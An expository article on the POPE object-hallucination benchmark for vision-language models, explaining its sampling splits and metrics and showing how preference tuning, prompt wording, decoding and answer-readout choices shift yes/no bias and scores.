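# Yes/No Answer Bias When Preference-Tuned Vision-Language Models Are Tested on POPE

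## What POPE measures and what preference tuning is

POPE (Polling-based Object Probing Evaluation) is a test for vision-language models, which take images and text as input and answer in text. It consists of yes/no questions about photographs, all of the form "Is there a chair in the image?" Half of the questions name an object that is in the photograph, and half name one that is not. Li, Du and colleagues (2023) introduced the test in *Evaluating Object Hallucination in Large Vision-Language Models*, and developers who train models to describe images more truthfully now routinely report POPE scores. A score depends on how well a model recognises objects and how readily it says yes, and training intended to reduce false descriptions can change both.

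### From captions to questions

Object hallucination occurs when a model describes an object that is not in the image. In the opening example from Li and colleagues, models mentioned a bottle, a beverage and a condiment when describing a picture that had none of them. POPE does not test for errors of number, colour or position, so a model can count four chairs where there are three without lowering its score.

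The older measure, CHAIR, comes from *Object Hallucination in Image Captioning* (2018). A program picks out the objects a caption mentions and compares them with the objects people have labelled in the image. CHAIRi is the share of object mentions that are false, and CHAIRs is the share of captions with at least one false object.

Li and colleagues found that CHAIR scores changed with things that had little to do with hallucination. When they asked LLaVA, an early open model, for "a short caption", its CHAIRi was 10.5%. When they asked for "a brief description", CHAIRi rose to 18.8% and the average caption grew from 64 words to 91. The change of wording also reversed the ranking of LLaVA and MultiModal-GPT. CHAIR also needs hand-written rules to match the words of a caption to object labels, and these rules work poorly on some models' captions. A yes/no question avoids most of these problems,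 because the tester chooses the object and the answer is a single word.

Li and colleagues checked whether models' answers to POPE's questions agree with what the models write when describing a picture freely. InstructBLIP answered no about 1,303 objects, none of which appeared in its captions. MiniGPT-4 answered no about 1,445, of which five appeared. InstructBLIP answered yes about all 664 objects that its captions mentioned, and MiniGPT-4 about 961 of 1,034. This is good evidence that POPE's questions measure something real, at least for these two models. Li and colleagues chose them because their answers were fairly balanced between yes and no, unlike those of the other three models they tested.

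### The questions and the metrics

The standard test uses 500 photographs from the validation set of COCO, a public collection in which people have labelled objects of 80 kinds. Each photograph has more than three labelled objects and gets six questions, three about present objects and three about absent ones. The resulting 3,000 questions make up one split. POPE has three splits (random, popular and adversarial), which differ in how the absent objects are chosen. *System-Mediated Attention Imbalances Make Vision-Language Models Say Yes* (Chan, Suresh and colleagues, 2026) includes an example photograph of a chair, a person and a dining table. The absent object is an airplane in the random split, a car in the popular split and a couch in the adversarial split.

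All the metrics are calculated from four counts. The counts below come from *CAST* (2026), a paper on steering a model's attention, and are for LLaVA-1.5-7B on the popular split. Most of the relevant experiments use this model, a successor to LLaVA with seven billion parameters.

| | Model says yes | Model says no | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Object present | 1,360 | 140 | 1,500 |
| Object absent | 274 | 1,226 | 1,500 |

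| Metric | Definition | Value here |
|---|---|---|
| Recall (H) | share of present-object questions that get a yes | 1,360 / 1,500 = 90.7% |
| False-alarm rate (F) | share of absent-object questions that get a yes | 274 / 1,500 = 18.3% |
| Precision | share of yes answers that are right | 1,360 / 1,634 = 83.2% |
| Accuracy | share of all answers that are right | 2,586 / 3,000 = 86.2% |
| F1 | harmonic mean of precision and recall | 86.8% |
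| Yes ratio (Y) | share of all questions that get a yes | 1,634 / 3,000 = 54.5% |

Li and colleagues chose F1 as their main metric and gave the yes ratio for reference. (Their one-line gloss of precision and recall is loose, but their numbers follow the standard definitions above.) Because exactly half of the questions concern present objects, recall and the false-alarm rate fix everything else:

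```
accuracy  = (1 + H - F) / 2
yes ratio = (H + F) / 2
F1        = 2H / (1 + H + F)
```

The first two lines can also be solved for H and F. If a model's accuracy A and yes ratio Y are written as fractions, then H = A + Y − ½ and F = Y − A + ½. This is often useful because many papers report accuracy and the yes ratio but not the false-alarm rate.

### Models that said yes to nearly everything

Three of the five models that Li and colleagues tested in 2023 hardly ever said no.

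| Model | Accuracy, random | F1, random | Yes ratio, random | Accuracy, adversarial | F1, adversarial | Yes ratio, adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MultiModal-GPT | 50.0 | 66.7 | 100.0 | 50.0 | 66.7 | 100.0 |
| mPLUG-Owl | 53.3 | 68.1 | 96.2 | 50.7 | 66.8 | 98.7 |
| LLaVA | 54.4 | 68.7 | 95.4 | 50.8 | 67.0 | 99.1 |
| MiniGPT-4 | 77.8 | 78.9 | 54.8 | 66.6 | 71.4 | 66.7 |
| InstructBLIP | 88.7 | 89.3 | 55.2 | 74.4 | 78.5 | 69.0 |

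A program that answers "yes" to every POPE question without opening the image gets an F1 of 67. Its recall and false-alarm rate are both 1, and its accuracy is 50%. On the adversarial split, MiniGPT-4 beats LLaVA by 16 points of accuracy but only 4 points of F1, because F1 counts yes as the positive class and so penalizes a model less for overusing it.

The same tendency to answer yes weakens one of the arguments for POPE. To show that the test is stable, Li and colleagues asked LLaVA the question in four wordings and found that F1 varied far less than CHAIRi did over four caption prompts (a standard deviation of 0.8 against 3.2). But the four F1 scores lay between 66.7 and 68.7, and LLaVA will score in that range on any wording to which it almost always answers yes. The stability may therefore come more from this tendency than from the test.

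A model has a yes-lean if it answers yes more often than the labels warrant, and a no-lean if it answers no more often than they warrant. Models no longer show the extreme yes-lean of 2023. *To See or To Please*, a paper from March 2026, reports POPE accuracy between 79.5% and 88.5% for nine newer models, on 200 questions per split. One of the nine, Phi-3.5-Vision, has a no-lean, answering yes to only 39% to 43% of the questions.

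The usual explanation for the yes-lean is that developers tune these models mostly on instructions whose answer is positive, an observation *CAST* repeats from earlier research. Chan and colleagues tested whether the cause could instead lie in the model's attention, which is the set of weights it gives to the preceding pieces of input when it computes each word of its answer. The input of LLaVA-1.5-7B consists of a fixed preamble (the system prompt), the image and the user's question. Earlier researchers had found that the preamble often gets more than 70% of the attention in such models, although it carries no information about the image. Chan and colleagues suspected that this leaves too little attention for the image and the question.

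To test this, they set the attention to the preamble to zero in the last eight of the model's 32 layers and redistributed it to the image and the question, in proportion to the attention each already had. They ran the altered model on six benchmarks made of paired prompts. In each pair, a small change to the image or the wording flips the right answer from yes to no, so a model that always says yes never answers both prompts correctly.

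On HallusionBench, a collection of illusions, charts and reasoning problems where 42% of the right answers are yes, the unaltered model answered yes 90% of the time and the altered one 60%. The share of pairs with both answers right rose from 9.8% to 19.1%. Accuracy improved on all six benchmarks except MME, where the unaltered model already answered yes too rarely. Removing the preamble's attention without reassigning it had little effect, and moving all of it to the question worked better than moving all of it to the image. That last result counts against the common view that these models simply attend too little to the image.

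On POPE the picture is more mixed:

| Split | Accuracy, before → after | Yes ratio, before → after | Recall, before → after | False-alarm rate, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 90.4 → 88.7 | 49.7 → 42.0 | 90.1 → 80.7 | 9.3 → 3.3 |
| Popular | 88.0 → 87.8 | 52.1 → 42.9 | 90.1 → 80.7 | 14.1 → 5.1 |
| Adversarial | 82.2 → 85.1 | 57.9 → 45.5 | 90.1 → 80.6 | 25.7 → 10.4 |

Chan and colleagues report the accuracies and yes ratios, and the last two columns are calculated from them using the algebra above. The altered model answers "no" more often, whether the object is present or absent. Its recall drops by about nine points in every split, and its accuracy improves only in the adversarial split, where the original model gave many false alarms. The account also doesn't carry over well to other models. The same change gave no consistent gain on the 13-billion-parameter version of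 LLaVA-1.5, and never more than half a percent on Qwen2-VL, which is from another model family. It therefore seems safest to treat the account as an explanation of the bias toward "yes" in LLaVA's smaller models only.

### Preference tuning

Developers usually build a vision-language model by connecting an image encoder to a language model, then training the combined model on example instructions and answers. Preference tuning is further training on pairs of replies to the same prompt, one better and one worse. A person, another AI model or a fixed rule may determine which reply is better. The base model is the model before preference tuning.

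The older method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). *Aligning Large Multimodal Models with Factually Augmented RLHF* (Sun, Shen and colleagues, 2023) brought it to vision-language models. The team first trained a model called LLaVA-SFT+ on example dialogues. Crowdworkers then compared two of its replies for each of 10,000 conversations and chose the one with fewer hallucinations, or the more helpful one if neither had any. The team used these choices to train a reward model, a second network that scores replies, and gave it extra facts such as human-written captions so that it could catch false statements. Finally, they trained LLaVA-SFT+ to produce high-scoring replies, with a penalty for drifting far from its original behavior. The resulting model is LLaVA-RLHF. Comparing it with LLaVA-1.5 instead of LLaVA-SFT+ would mix the effect of RLHF with differences in earlier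 training.

*Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) introduced a simpler method, DPO, which needs neither a separate reward model nor reinforcement learning. It trains the model on the pairs themselves, by minimising this loss, averaged over all pairs:

```
loss = -log σ( β·log[ p(better) / p0(better) ] - β·log[ p(worse) / p0(worse) ] )
```

Here p is the probability that the model in training gives to a reply, and p0 is the probability under a frozen copy of the starting model. The logistic function σ maps any number to between 0 and 1, and β controls how close the model stays to the frozen copy. The loss falls when the better reply becomes more likely, relative to the worse one, than it was under the starting model. The loss has no term for truth or for images, so what the model learns depends on how the better replies differ from the worse ones, and much of the work in this field goes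 into constructing the pairs.

Four public checkpoints (saved sets of trained weights) of LLaVA-1.5-7B appear repeatedly in the POPE literature. All four were trained with DPO or a close variant, and they differ mainly in who or what judges the replies.

- HA-DPO, by Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond Hallucinations*, uses GPT-4 as editor. GPT-4 checks a model's description against detailed human annotations and corrects the false parts, then rewrites both versions in one style. Without that last step the model learned the difference in style, and in time its answers collapsed into repetition.
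- RLAIF-V, by Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *RLAIF-V*, relies on AI feedback, which means that a model does the judging that people do in RLHF. A language model splits each reply into single claims and turns each claim into a yes/no question. A larger open model, LLaVA-NeXT, answers the questions, and the reply with fewer rejected claims wins.
- CSR, by Zhou, Fan and colleagues (2024), in *Calibrated Self-Rewarding Vision Language Models*, has the model score its own sentences by how probable it finds them. A separate measure of how well each sentence matches the image corrects the score, and the cycle of scoring and training repeats.
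- CHAIR-DPO, by Compagnoni, Caffagni and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Hallucinations in Multimodal LLMs via Object-aware Preference Optimization*, uses a rule. An object detector lists what is in the image, and of two replies the one with the lower CHAIRi wins. Ties drop out, which left about 70,000 pairs.

Published results for such checkpoints often look like improvements. Zhao and colleagues found that HA-DPO raised the accuracy of LLaVA-1.5-7B on the popular split from 86.2% to 87.9% and lowered the yes ratio from 54.5% to 49.8%. By the algebra above, the false-alarm rate fell from 18.3% to 11.9%, and recall fell from 90.7% to 87.7%. Lee (2026) ran the public HA-DPO checkpoint on the same split in *Say Less, Hallucinate Less?* and found that the yes ratio again fell, from 41.8% to 39.2%, but accuracy also fell, from 87.2% to 85.7%. Both papers used LLaVA-1.5-7B as the base model,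 but it leaned toward yes in Zhao's results and toward no in Lee's. In Lee's runs, the other three checkpoints also answered yes less often than the base model in every split, though for CSR the change was only 0.2 or 0.3 points.

A model will raise fewer false alarms if it recognises objects better, but also if it recognises them only as well as before and has become more reluctant to say "yes". If a tuned model scores higher and also says "no" more often, the higher score alone doesn't show whether its recognition has improved.

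## Choosing the absent objects: random, popular and adversarial questions

A model that says "no" more often can gain or lose on POPE, and how much depends on which absent objects the questions name. Hardly any model reports a giraffe in a photograph of a kitchen, so saying "no" more often corrects few errors on that question. It can correct more when the question names a missing cup, which many models report.

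### The three sampling procedures

The program that builds POPE takes the present objects straight from a photograph's labels. For the three absent ones, Li and colleagues give a different procedure for each split:

- Random: draw three absent objects by chance.
- Popular: rank all objects by how often they appear in the image collection, go down the ranking, and take the first three that are absent from this photograph.
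- Adversarial: rank all objects by how often they appear together with the objects in this photograph, and take the first three that are absent.

For example, a photograph of an empty kitchen might have four labelled objects: an oven, a refrigerator, a sink and a bowl. The program asks about the first three. Random sampling might return a giraffe, a surfboard and an umbrella. If the most common objects in the collection are, in descending order, person, chair, car and dining table, popular sampling returns person, chair and car. If the kitchen had a chair, popular sampling would skip it and take the dining table instead. Adversarial sampling needs counts of how many images contain both objects in a pair. The counts below are invented.

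| Absent object | with oven | with refrigerator | with sink | with bowl | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microwave | 14 | 13 | 10 | 6 | 43 |
| Bottle | 9 | 10 | 11 | 12 | 42 |
| Cup | 8 | 8 | 9 | 16 | 41 |
| Person | 7 | 6 | 8 | 13 | 34 |
| Toilet | 0 | 0 | 15 | 0 | 15 |

By the totals, the adversarial questions are about a microwave, a bottle and a cup.

*What Makes "Good" Distractors for Object Hallucination Evaluation in Large Vision-Language Models?* (Xie, Xiao and colleagues, 2025) describes the procedure a little differently. In its account, POPE goes through the present objects one at a time and pairs each with the absent object most closely related to it. In the kitchen, the oven would be paired with the microwave, the refrigerator with the bottle (because the microwave is already used), and the sink with the toilet, because many sinks are in bathrooms. It is much easier to rule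 out a toilet than a cup in a kitchen, so a split built this way would contain some easy questions.

Li and colleagues' published code counts object frequencies and co-occurrences over the selected images, 500 by default, so the counts for rarer objects rest on few photographs. *One-shot Optimized Steering Vector for Hallucination Mitigation for VLMs* (2026) describes popular sampling as drawing from the "top half" of the most frequent categories, which would mean 40 kinds of object instead of the handful at the top of the ranking. The paper uses the official benchmark, so this is probably loose wording, but a test built to that description would be easier. For anyone rebuilding the test, the published question files are the safest choice.

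### Why frequent and co-occurring objects

Li and colleagues based the popular and adversarial procedures on a pattern they found in captions. For each image, they computed the share of a model's hallucinated objects that were among the ten most common in COCO, then averaged the shares over images. The average was between 42% and 55% for the four models they examined, although ten objects are only an eighth of COCO's 80 kinds. For the 30 most common objects, it was 67% to 75%.

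Li and colleagues did the same for objects that often appear together. In images with a dining table, 56% to 66% of the hallucinated objects were among the ten that most often appear with one. The range was 52% to 59% for chairs and 60% to 76% for cars. Chairs and cups often appear with dining tables but are also common in general, so these figures don't cleanly separate the effect of appearing together from the effect of being common. Li and colleagues suspect that the models learned both tendencies from their instruction data, most of which comes from COCO images, but they did not test this by retraining a model on different data.

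POPE's adversarial questions can be made harder. Xie and colleagues object that co-occurrence counts do not reflect what is in the particular photograph. Their own test, HOPE, uses CLIP, a model that scores how well a text fits an image, to pick the absent objects that best fit each photograph. On Objects365, a collection with 365 kinds of object, this lowered the precision of all six models tested by 5 to 10 points compared with choosing by co-occurrence. For Qwen2-VL-7B, precision fell from 85.9% to 76.5%.

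They also combined these two sets of absent objects with a third, chosen by similarity to the present objects, and Qwen2-VL's precision fell to 61.5%. That figure is weaker evidence because precision probably fell mainly from asking about more absent objects. Per 100 present-object questions, the model gave about 12, 18 and 23 false alarms on the separate sets and 47 on the combined one. POPE avoids this problem by asking equal numbers of questions about present and absent objects.

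### Recall stays the same in every split

Neuhaus and Hein (2025) point out in *RePOPE* that the three splits share the same photographs and present-object questions. In their results for 17 models, each model gives the same number of correct "yes" answers in all three splits. Any difference in a model's scores between splits therefore comes from the false-alarm rate.

Li and colleagues' results for InstructBLIP show how large the difference can be. The false-alarm rates are calculated from the accuracy and the yes ratio.

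| Split | Recall | False-alarm rate | Yes ratio | Accuracy | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 93.9 | 16.5 | 55.2 | 88.7 | 89.3 |
| Popular | 93.9 | 31.2 | 62.6 | 81.4 | 83.5 |
| Adversarial | 93.3 | 44.6 | 69.0 | 74.4 | 78.5 |

The small dip in recall is nine answers out of 1,500. Recall equals accuracy plus the yes ratio minus one half, so the sum of accuracy and yes ratio should be nearly constant across splits. Readers can check this in any published table. If the sum varies by more than a few tenths of a point, the testers may have sampled answers at random instead of taking the most likely one, or used question files that don't match.

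If recall stays the same from one split to another, the yes ratio rises by exactly half as much as the false-alarm rate. *To See or To Please* reports the yes ratio of each of its nine models on each split, and these figures pass the check above. The recall and false-alarm columns are again calculated.

| Model | Yes ratio, random → adversarial | Rise | Recall | False-alarm rate, random → adversarial |
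|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pixtral-12B | 57.0 → 69.5 | 12.5 | 92 | 22 → 47 |
| Molmo2-4B | 55.0 → 67.5 | 12.5 | 95 | 15 → 40 |
| Llama-3.2-11B | 52.0 → 62.5 | 10.5 | 93 | 11 → 32 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 41.5 → 51.5 | 10.0 | 83 | 0 → 20 |
| LLaVA-NeXT-7B | 44.0 → 52.0 | 8.0 | 86 | 2 → 18 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 43.0 → 50.0 | 7.0 | 85 | 1 → 15 |
| Phi-3.5-Vision | 39.0 → 43.0 | 4.0 | 76 | 2 → 10 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 37.0 → 38.0 | 1.0 | 74 | 0 → 2 |
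| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 37.5 → 38.5 | 1.0 | 75 | 0 → 2 |

*To See or To Please* treats the rise in false alarms as a measure of how easily a model is misled by objects that usually appear together, and describes the Qwen2.5-VL models as well calibrated. Low recall may be a simpler explanation for at least part of the pattern. The three models with the smallest rise also have the lowest recall, missing about a quarter of the objects that are present. A model that tends to answer "no" will give few false alarms in any split, whether or not it is good at telling absent objects from present ones. The samples are also small. With 200 questions per split, each false-alarm rate is based on 100 absent objects. A rate of 20% has a standard error of 4 points, and the one-point rise for Qwen2.5-VL reflects two answers.

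### The best threshold differs by split

A model's yes/no margin on a question is its log-odds of answering "yes" against "no", and the threshold is the margin above which the answer counts as "yes". Raising the threshold makes the model say "no" more often without changing how it processes the image. Recall falls by the same amount in every split, because the present-object questions are the same. Accuracy rises only if the false-alarm rate falls by more than recall does, and the adversarial split has many more false alarms to remove.

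A made-up model shows the size of the effect. Suppose its margins for present objects follow a bell curve centred on 2. Its margins for absent objects follow curves centred on −2 in the random split, −1 in the popular split and 0 in the adversarial split, and every curve has a standard deviation of 1.5. Raising the threshold from 0 to 1 then has these effects:

| Split | Recall | False-alarm rate | Accuracy |
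|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 90.9 → 74.8 | 9.1 → 2.3 | 90.9 → 86.2 |
| Popular | 90.9 → 74.8 | 25.2 → 9.1 | 82.8 → 82.8 |
| Adversarial | 90.9 → 74.8 | 50.0 → 25.2 | 70.4 → 74.8 |
| Average | 90.9 → 74.8 | 28.1 → 12.2 | 81.4 → 81.3 |

With curves of equal width, accuracy is highest when the threshold is midway between the two centres, which is 0 for the random split, 0.5 for the popular split and 1 for the adversarial split. No single threshold is best for all three. The average accuracy barely changes, although the model now misses a quarter of the objects that are present and accuracy on two of the three splits has changed by more than four points, rising on one and falling on the other.

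Real models show the same asymmetry. Neuhaus and Hein tested InternVL2.5-26B and its preference-tuned version, InternVL2.5-26B-MPO, which says "yes" more often. The tuned model's recall is 2.5 points higher in every split, up from 93.5% to 95.9%, while its false-alarm rate is 3.1 points higher in the random split, 6.0 in the popular and 9.7 in the adversarial. Its accuracy is therefore lower by 0.3, 1.8 and 3.6 points. A lower threshold for answering "yes" would produce this pattern, but the counts alone can't rule out that the tuning also changed how well the model recognises objects.

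A move toward "yes" can also help in one question set and hurt in another. Yin, Si and Wang (2025), in *The Mirage of Performance Gains*, studied visual contrastive decoding (VCD), which involves no training. It runs the model on the original image and on a distorted copy, then favours answers that the original supports more strongly. With LLaVA-1.5-7B it raised the yes ratio in both of these sets:

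| Question set | Yes ratio | Accuracy | Recall | False-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COCO, random | 39.2 → 46.4 | 87.1 → 88.6 | 76.3 → 85.0 | 2.1 → 7.8 |
| GQA, adversarial | 54.0 → 63.3 | 80.9 → 78.0 | 84.9 → 91.3 | 23.1 → 35.3 |

The model initially leaned toward "no" on the first set and "yes" on the second, so the same shift in its answers brought it closer to balance on one set and further from balance on the other. The two sets also use different images, so comparing them doesn't isolate the effect of how the absent objects were chosen.

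Published gains for VCD also vary by split. *Evidence-Calibrated Selective Decoding for Reliable Visual Question Answering* (2026) collects them and warns that an average can hide the smaller ones. On GQA images, LLaVA-1.5's F1 rose by 3.9 points in the popular split and by 2.7 in the adversarial split. This difference is expected from a method that mostly makes a model say "yes" more often.

### A-OKVQA, GQA and automatic labels

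Many papers also report POPE results on images from A-OKVQA, a collection of questions that call for outside knowledge, and GQA, a collection of questions about everyday scenes. POPE uses only the photographs from these collections. Each version has as many questions as the COCO one, which brings the total to 27,000 (Fieback, Balar and colleagues, 2025, *Efficient Contrastive Decoding with Probabilistic Hallucination Detection*).

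Li and colleagues built these versions with SEEM, a segmentation model that outlines and names the objects in an image, instead of labels made by people. They also relabelled COCO images with SEEM, which makes it possible to separate the effect of the labels from that of the photographs. These are InstructBLIP's results, with calculated false-alarm rates:

| Photographs and labels | Recall | False-alarm rate, random | Popular | Adversarial |
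|---|---|---|---|---|
| COCO, human labels | 93–94 | 16.5 | 31.2 | 44.6 |
| COCO, SEEM labels | 96.1 | 22.9 | 53.6 | 71.1 |
| A-OKVQA, SEEM labels | 97.0 | 25.5 | 46.9 | 66.1 |
| GQA, SEEM labels | 93.6 | 25.8 | 49.9 | 65.0 |

With SEEM's labels, COCO is about as hard for InstructBLIP as the other two sources. Most of the extra difficulty of the A-OKVQA and GQA versions therefore seems to come from the labels. (InstructBLIP had also trained on A-OKVQA, so its results there need some caution.)

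Li and colleagues attribute the difficulty to SEEM's finer division of the image into objects. Another possibility is that SEEM overlooks objects, as human labellers sometimes do, in which case a correct "yes" would count as a false alarm. But missed objects are unlikely to explain most of InstructBLIP's errors. BLIP, a smaller model trained to answer questions about images, recognised 89.5% of the present objects in the A-OKVQA version and gave false alarms on only 25% of the adversarial ones. If most of those "absent" objects were really in the photographs, BLIP should have said "yes" to many more of them.

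Switching from human labels to SEEM's moved models' yes ratios in different directions. On COCO's random split, MiniGPT-4's yes ratio fell from 54.8% to 40.6%, with recall dropping from 82.7% to 64.4% and the false-alarm rate from 27.0% to 16.9%. InstructBLIP's yes ratio rose from 55.2% to 59.5%. A difference in yes ratio between a base model and its tuned version is therefore meaningful only if both answered questions built from the same labels.

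## Asking the question and reading the answer

Two runs of the same model on the same POPE questions can give yes ratios more than ten points apart. Testers choose the wording of the question, any text added after it, the template around it, the method for picking a reply from the model's probabilities, and the numerical precision. They also choose a readout, the rule that turns the output into a yes or a no. Each choice can change the yes ratio or the accuracy without any change to the model's training.

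### Wording, suffix and template

Yin and colleagues give better evidence on the effect of wording than Li and colleagues, who tested a LLaVA model that almost always said yes. Yin's team added "Answer Yes if possible" after each question, which contains no information about the picture.

| Model | Yes ratio, random | Accuracy, random | Yes ratio, adversarial | Accuracy, adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
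| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 39.2 → 40.2 | 87.1 → 87.6 | 42.6 → 44.0 | 83.6 → 83.7 |
| LLaVA-1.5-13B | 38.7 → 45.7 | 86.7 → 90.2 | 41.0 → 51.3 | 84.3 → 84.5 |
| Qwen-VL-Chat-7B | 37.8 → 41.5 | 85.9 → 87.3 | 39.7 → 45.2 | 84.0 → 84.1 |

Adding the sentence to the prompt raised the 13-billion-parameter LLaVA's accuracy on the random split by 3.5 points, a gain many papers would report as reduced hallucination. The same sentence changed the yes ratio by one point for the smaller LLaVA and seven points for the larger one. A phrase may also affect a tuned model more or less than its base model, so using the same prompt for both doesn't fully remove the prompt's influence on the comparison.

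Most testers end the question with a request for a short reply. In LLaVA's own evaluation, the request is for a single word or phrase. EvalScope, a general evaluation tool, adds "Please answer YES or NO without an explanation." The capital letters can affect how the answer is read, as explained below.

The chat template is the fixed text around the question that marks where the user's turn ends and the model's begins. In *Token-Set Choice Confounds POPE*, Jayakumar and Thilak (2026) ran LLaVA-1.6-Mistral-7B on the first 500 adversarial questions with both the LLaVA-1.5 template and the model's own.

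| Template | Yes ratio | Recall | False-alarm rate | Accuracy | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5's | 54.6 | 91.2 | 18.0 | 86.6 | 87.2 |
| The model's own | 41.4 | 78.8 | 4.0 | 87.4 | 86.2 |

The false-alarm rates and accuracies are calculated from the other columns. Changing the template moved the yes ratio by 13 points, while preference tuning moved it by at most 9.3 points across the four checkpoints in Lee's runs. One template has higher accuracy and the other has higher F1, so a tester could present either as better.

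### Decoding and numerical precision

With greedy decoding, the program always takes the most probable next piece of text. With sampling, it draws one at random according to the probabilities. Yin and colleagues describe a photograph without a cell phone for which LLaVA-1.5-7B gives "Yes" a probability of 8.8% and "No" 91.2%. Greedy decoding always returns the right answer here, and sampling returns the wrong one about once in eleven tries.

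Over the whole random split, sampling lowered this model's accuracy from 87.1% to 83.6% but barely changed the yes ratio, which went from 39.2% to 39.8%. These figures imply that recall fell from 76.3% to 73.4% and the false-alarm rate rose from 2.1% to 6.2%, changes that nearly cancel in the yes ratio. If a method is tested with greedy decoding and its baseline with sampling, the method will therefore seem to improve recognition even if it does nothing. This accounts for part of the published gains from contrastive decoding. An's copy of LLaVA's run script, *pope.sh*, sets the temperature to 0, which means greedy decoding.

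Numerical precision has a smaller effect, at least at 16 bits. 16-bit scores are coarse enough that "Yes" and "No" sometimes tie. In one adversarial run, Jayakumar and Thilak found exact ties on 8 of 3,000 questions. A second run gave the same answer on all but two. Lee notes that changing the batch size can also flip near-ties, and so kept it fixed within each run. Eight answers are 0.27% of a split, and the preference-tuned checkpoint CSR moved the yes ratio by about that much in Lee's runs. That shift is too small to interpret without knowing how many ties there were.

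Storing the model's weights in 4 bits lets it run on a small graphics card, but is a much coarser approximation. Its effect on the yes ratio is unclear because Jayakumar and Thilak ran LLaVA-1.5-7B only with 4-bit weights.

### Finding a yes or a no in the text

LLaVA's scoring script, *eval pope*, keeps the text of each reply before the first full stop, deletes the commas and splits the rest at the spaces. If one of the resulting words is exactly "No", "no" or "not", the reply counts as no. Every other reply counts as yes, including an empty one. Another project's copy of *eval pope* has the same rule.

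This works well for one-word replies and poorly for many sentences. These are made-up replies to a question about a chair:

| Reply | Counts as |
|---|---|
| No, there is no chair. | no |
| There isn't a chair in the image. | yes |
| I can't see one. | yes |
| NO | yes |
| Let me look at the photo. No, I see only a table. | yes |
| Yes, a chair that is not in use. | no |

This script would report a yes ratio of 100% for a model that answers "YES" or "NO" in capitals, as EvalScope requests. Searching for the letters "no" instead of the whole word causes a different error, because "snowboard", one of COCO's 80 objects, contains them.

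The default matters most when tuning has changed the style of the replies. Suppose a base model always answers in one word, and its tuned version correctly answers 100 of the 1,500 questions about absent objects with "There isn't a ...". A script that defaults to yes counts these replies as false alarms. The false-alarm rate rises by 6.7 points, the yes ratio rises by 3.3 points, and accuracy falls by 3.3 points, although the model made no new mistakes. A script that defaults to no would count replies such as "A wooden chair stands by the window" as no, which would lower recall and make the tuned model look more reluctant to say yes than it is.

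Li and colleagues acknowledge that their scoring matches words and can go wrong when a reply contains neither "yes" nor "no". Before using any script, including the official one, a tester can run it on the replies in the table and see what it returns. It is safer to put replies with no clear answer in a third category and count them separately for present and absent objects.

### Comparing token scores

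The alternative is to skip the text and read the model's scores directly. A language model works with tokens, pieces of text that each have an ID number in its vocabulary. At each step it computes a score for every token, and the difference between two scores is the log-odds of one token against the other. One step therefore gives a yes/no margin for each question. But each answer has several tokens: LLaVA-1.5-7B has four for "yes" ("yes" and "Yes", each with and without a leading space) and four for "no".

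Jayakumar and Thilak tested the effect of comparing only two of these eight. They asked LLaVA-1.5-7B all 9,000 COCO questions with greedy decoding and recorded the first token of each reply. It was "Yes" with a leading space 3,893 times and "No" with a leading space 5,107 times. They then applied two readouts to the same outputs. One compares the scores of lower-case "yes" and "no" without a space (IDs 3582 and 1217), neither of which the model ever produced as a first token. The other compares the highest score among the four spellings of yes with the highest among the four spellings of no.

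| Split | Yes ratio, two IDs / eight IDs | Recall | False-alarm rate | Accuracy | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 64.4 / 41.1 | 96.1 / 79.4 | 32.7 / 2.9 | 81.7 / 88.3 | 84.0 / 87.1 |
| Popular | 70.7 / 43.4 | 96.1 / 79.4 | 45.3 / 7.5 | 75.4 / 86.0 | 79.6 / 85.0 |
| Adversarial | 76.0 / 45.2 | 95.9 / 78.3 | 56.1 / 12.1 | 69.9 / 83.1 | 76.1 / 82.2 |

On the adversarial split, the choice of tokens changes the yes ratio by 31 points and accuracy by 13, but F1 by only 6, even though the model's answers are the same in both cases.

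The two-ID readout matched every "Yes" reply but misread 924 of the 1,644 "No" replies in the adversarial split as yes. In every split, it misread about 81% of the "No" replies to questions about present objects. For absent objects, it misread 50% in the adversarial split, 41% in the popular split and 31% in the random split. The scores of the unused spellings therefore seem to follow the model's leaning toward yes or no to some extent, and reading them has an effect like lowering the threshold. Jayakumar and Thilak did not save the individual scores, so they could not measure how closely the scores of the unused spellings follow that leaning.

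They repeated the audit on four more models, again with 9,000 questions each. These are the adversarial F1 scores:

| Model | LLaVA-1.5's two IDs | LLaVA-1.5's eight IDs | IDs from the model's own tokenizer | Text search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.6-Mistral-7B | 66.7 | 0.0 | 85.2 | 85.2 |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 66.7 | 0.0 | 84.6 | 84.6 |
| mPLUG-Owl2-7B | 77.5 | 80.0 | 80.0 | 80.0 |
| InstructBLIP-7B | 70.7 | 81.8 | 81.8 | 66.7 |

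A tokenizer splits text into tokens, and the same ID number can stand for different tokens in different tokenizers. When the readout used LLaVA-1.5's eight IDs on LLaVA-1.6-Mistral and Qwen2-VL, it returned "no" for every question, which gives an F1 of zero. The eight IDs work for mPLUG-Owl2 and InstructBLIP because they share LLaVA-1.5's vocabulary. Looking up the IDs in each model's own tokenizer worked for all of the models. Text search failed on InstructBLIP, scoring every reply as "yes", because the text it searched did not begin with the answer.

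The recommended readout, in outline, is:

```
yes_ids = IDs of "yes", "Yes", " yes", " Yes"  (keep those that are one token)
no_ids  = IDs of "no", "No", " no", " No"      (keep those that are one token)
margin  = max(score of yes_ids) - max(score of no_ids)
answer  = yes if margin > 0, otherwise no
```

Taking the maximum matches greedy decoding, which picks the token with the highest score. Jayakumar and Thilak prove that, apart from ties, this readout agrees with the first word of the reply whenever that word is in one of the two lists. If a tuned model starts its reply with "The" or "There", the readout still returns an answer, but that answer may not match the rest of the reply.

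The audit does not show that any published result is wrong. Jayakumar and Thilak looked at six papers with adversarial scores for LLaVA-1.5-7B, whose baseline F1 scores ranged from 73.5 to 82.1. Five of the six reported gains smaller than the 6.1 points that the readout alone can produce. None of the papers describes its readout, so readers can't tell whether any of them compared the wrong tokens. The size of the effect may also differ at precisions above 4 bits.

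### Why published yes ratios for LLaVA-1.5-7B differ

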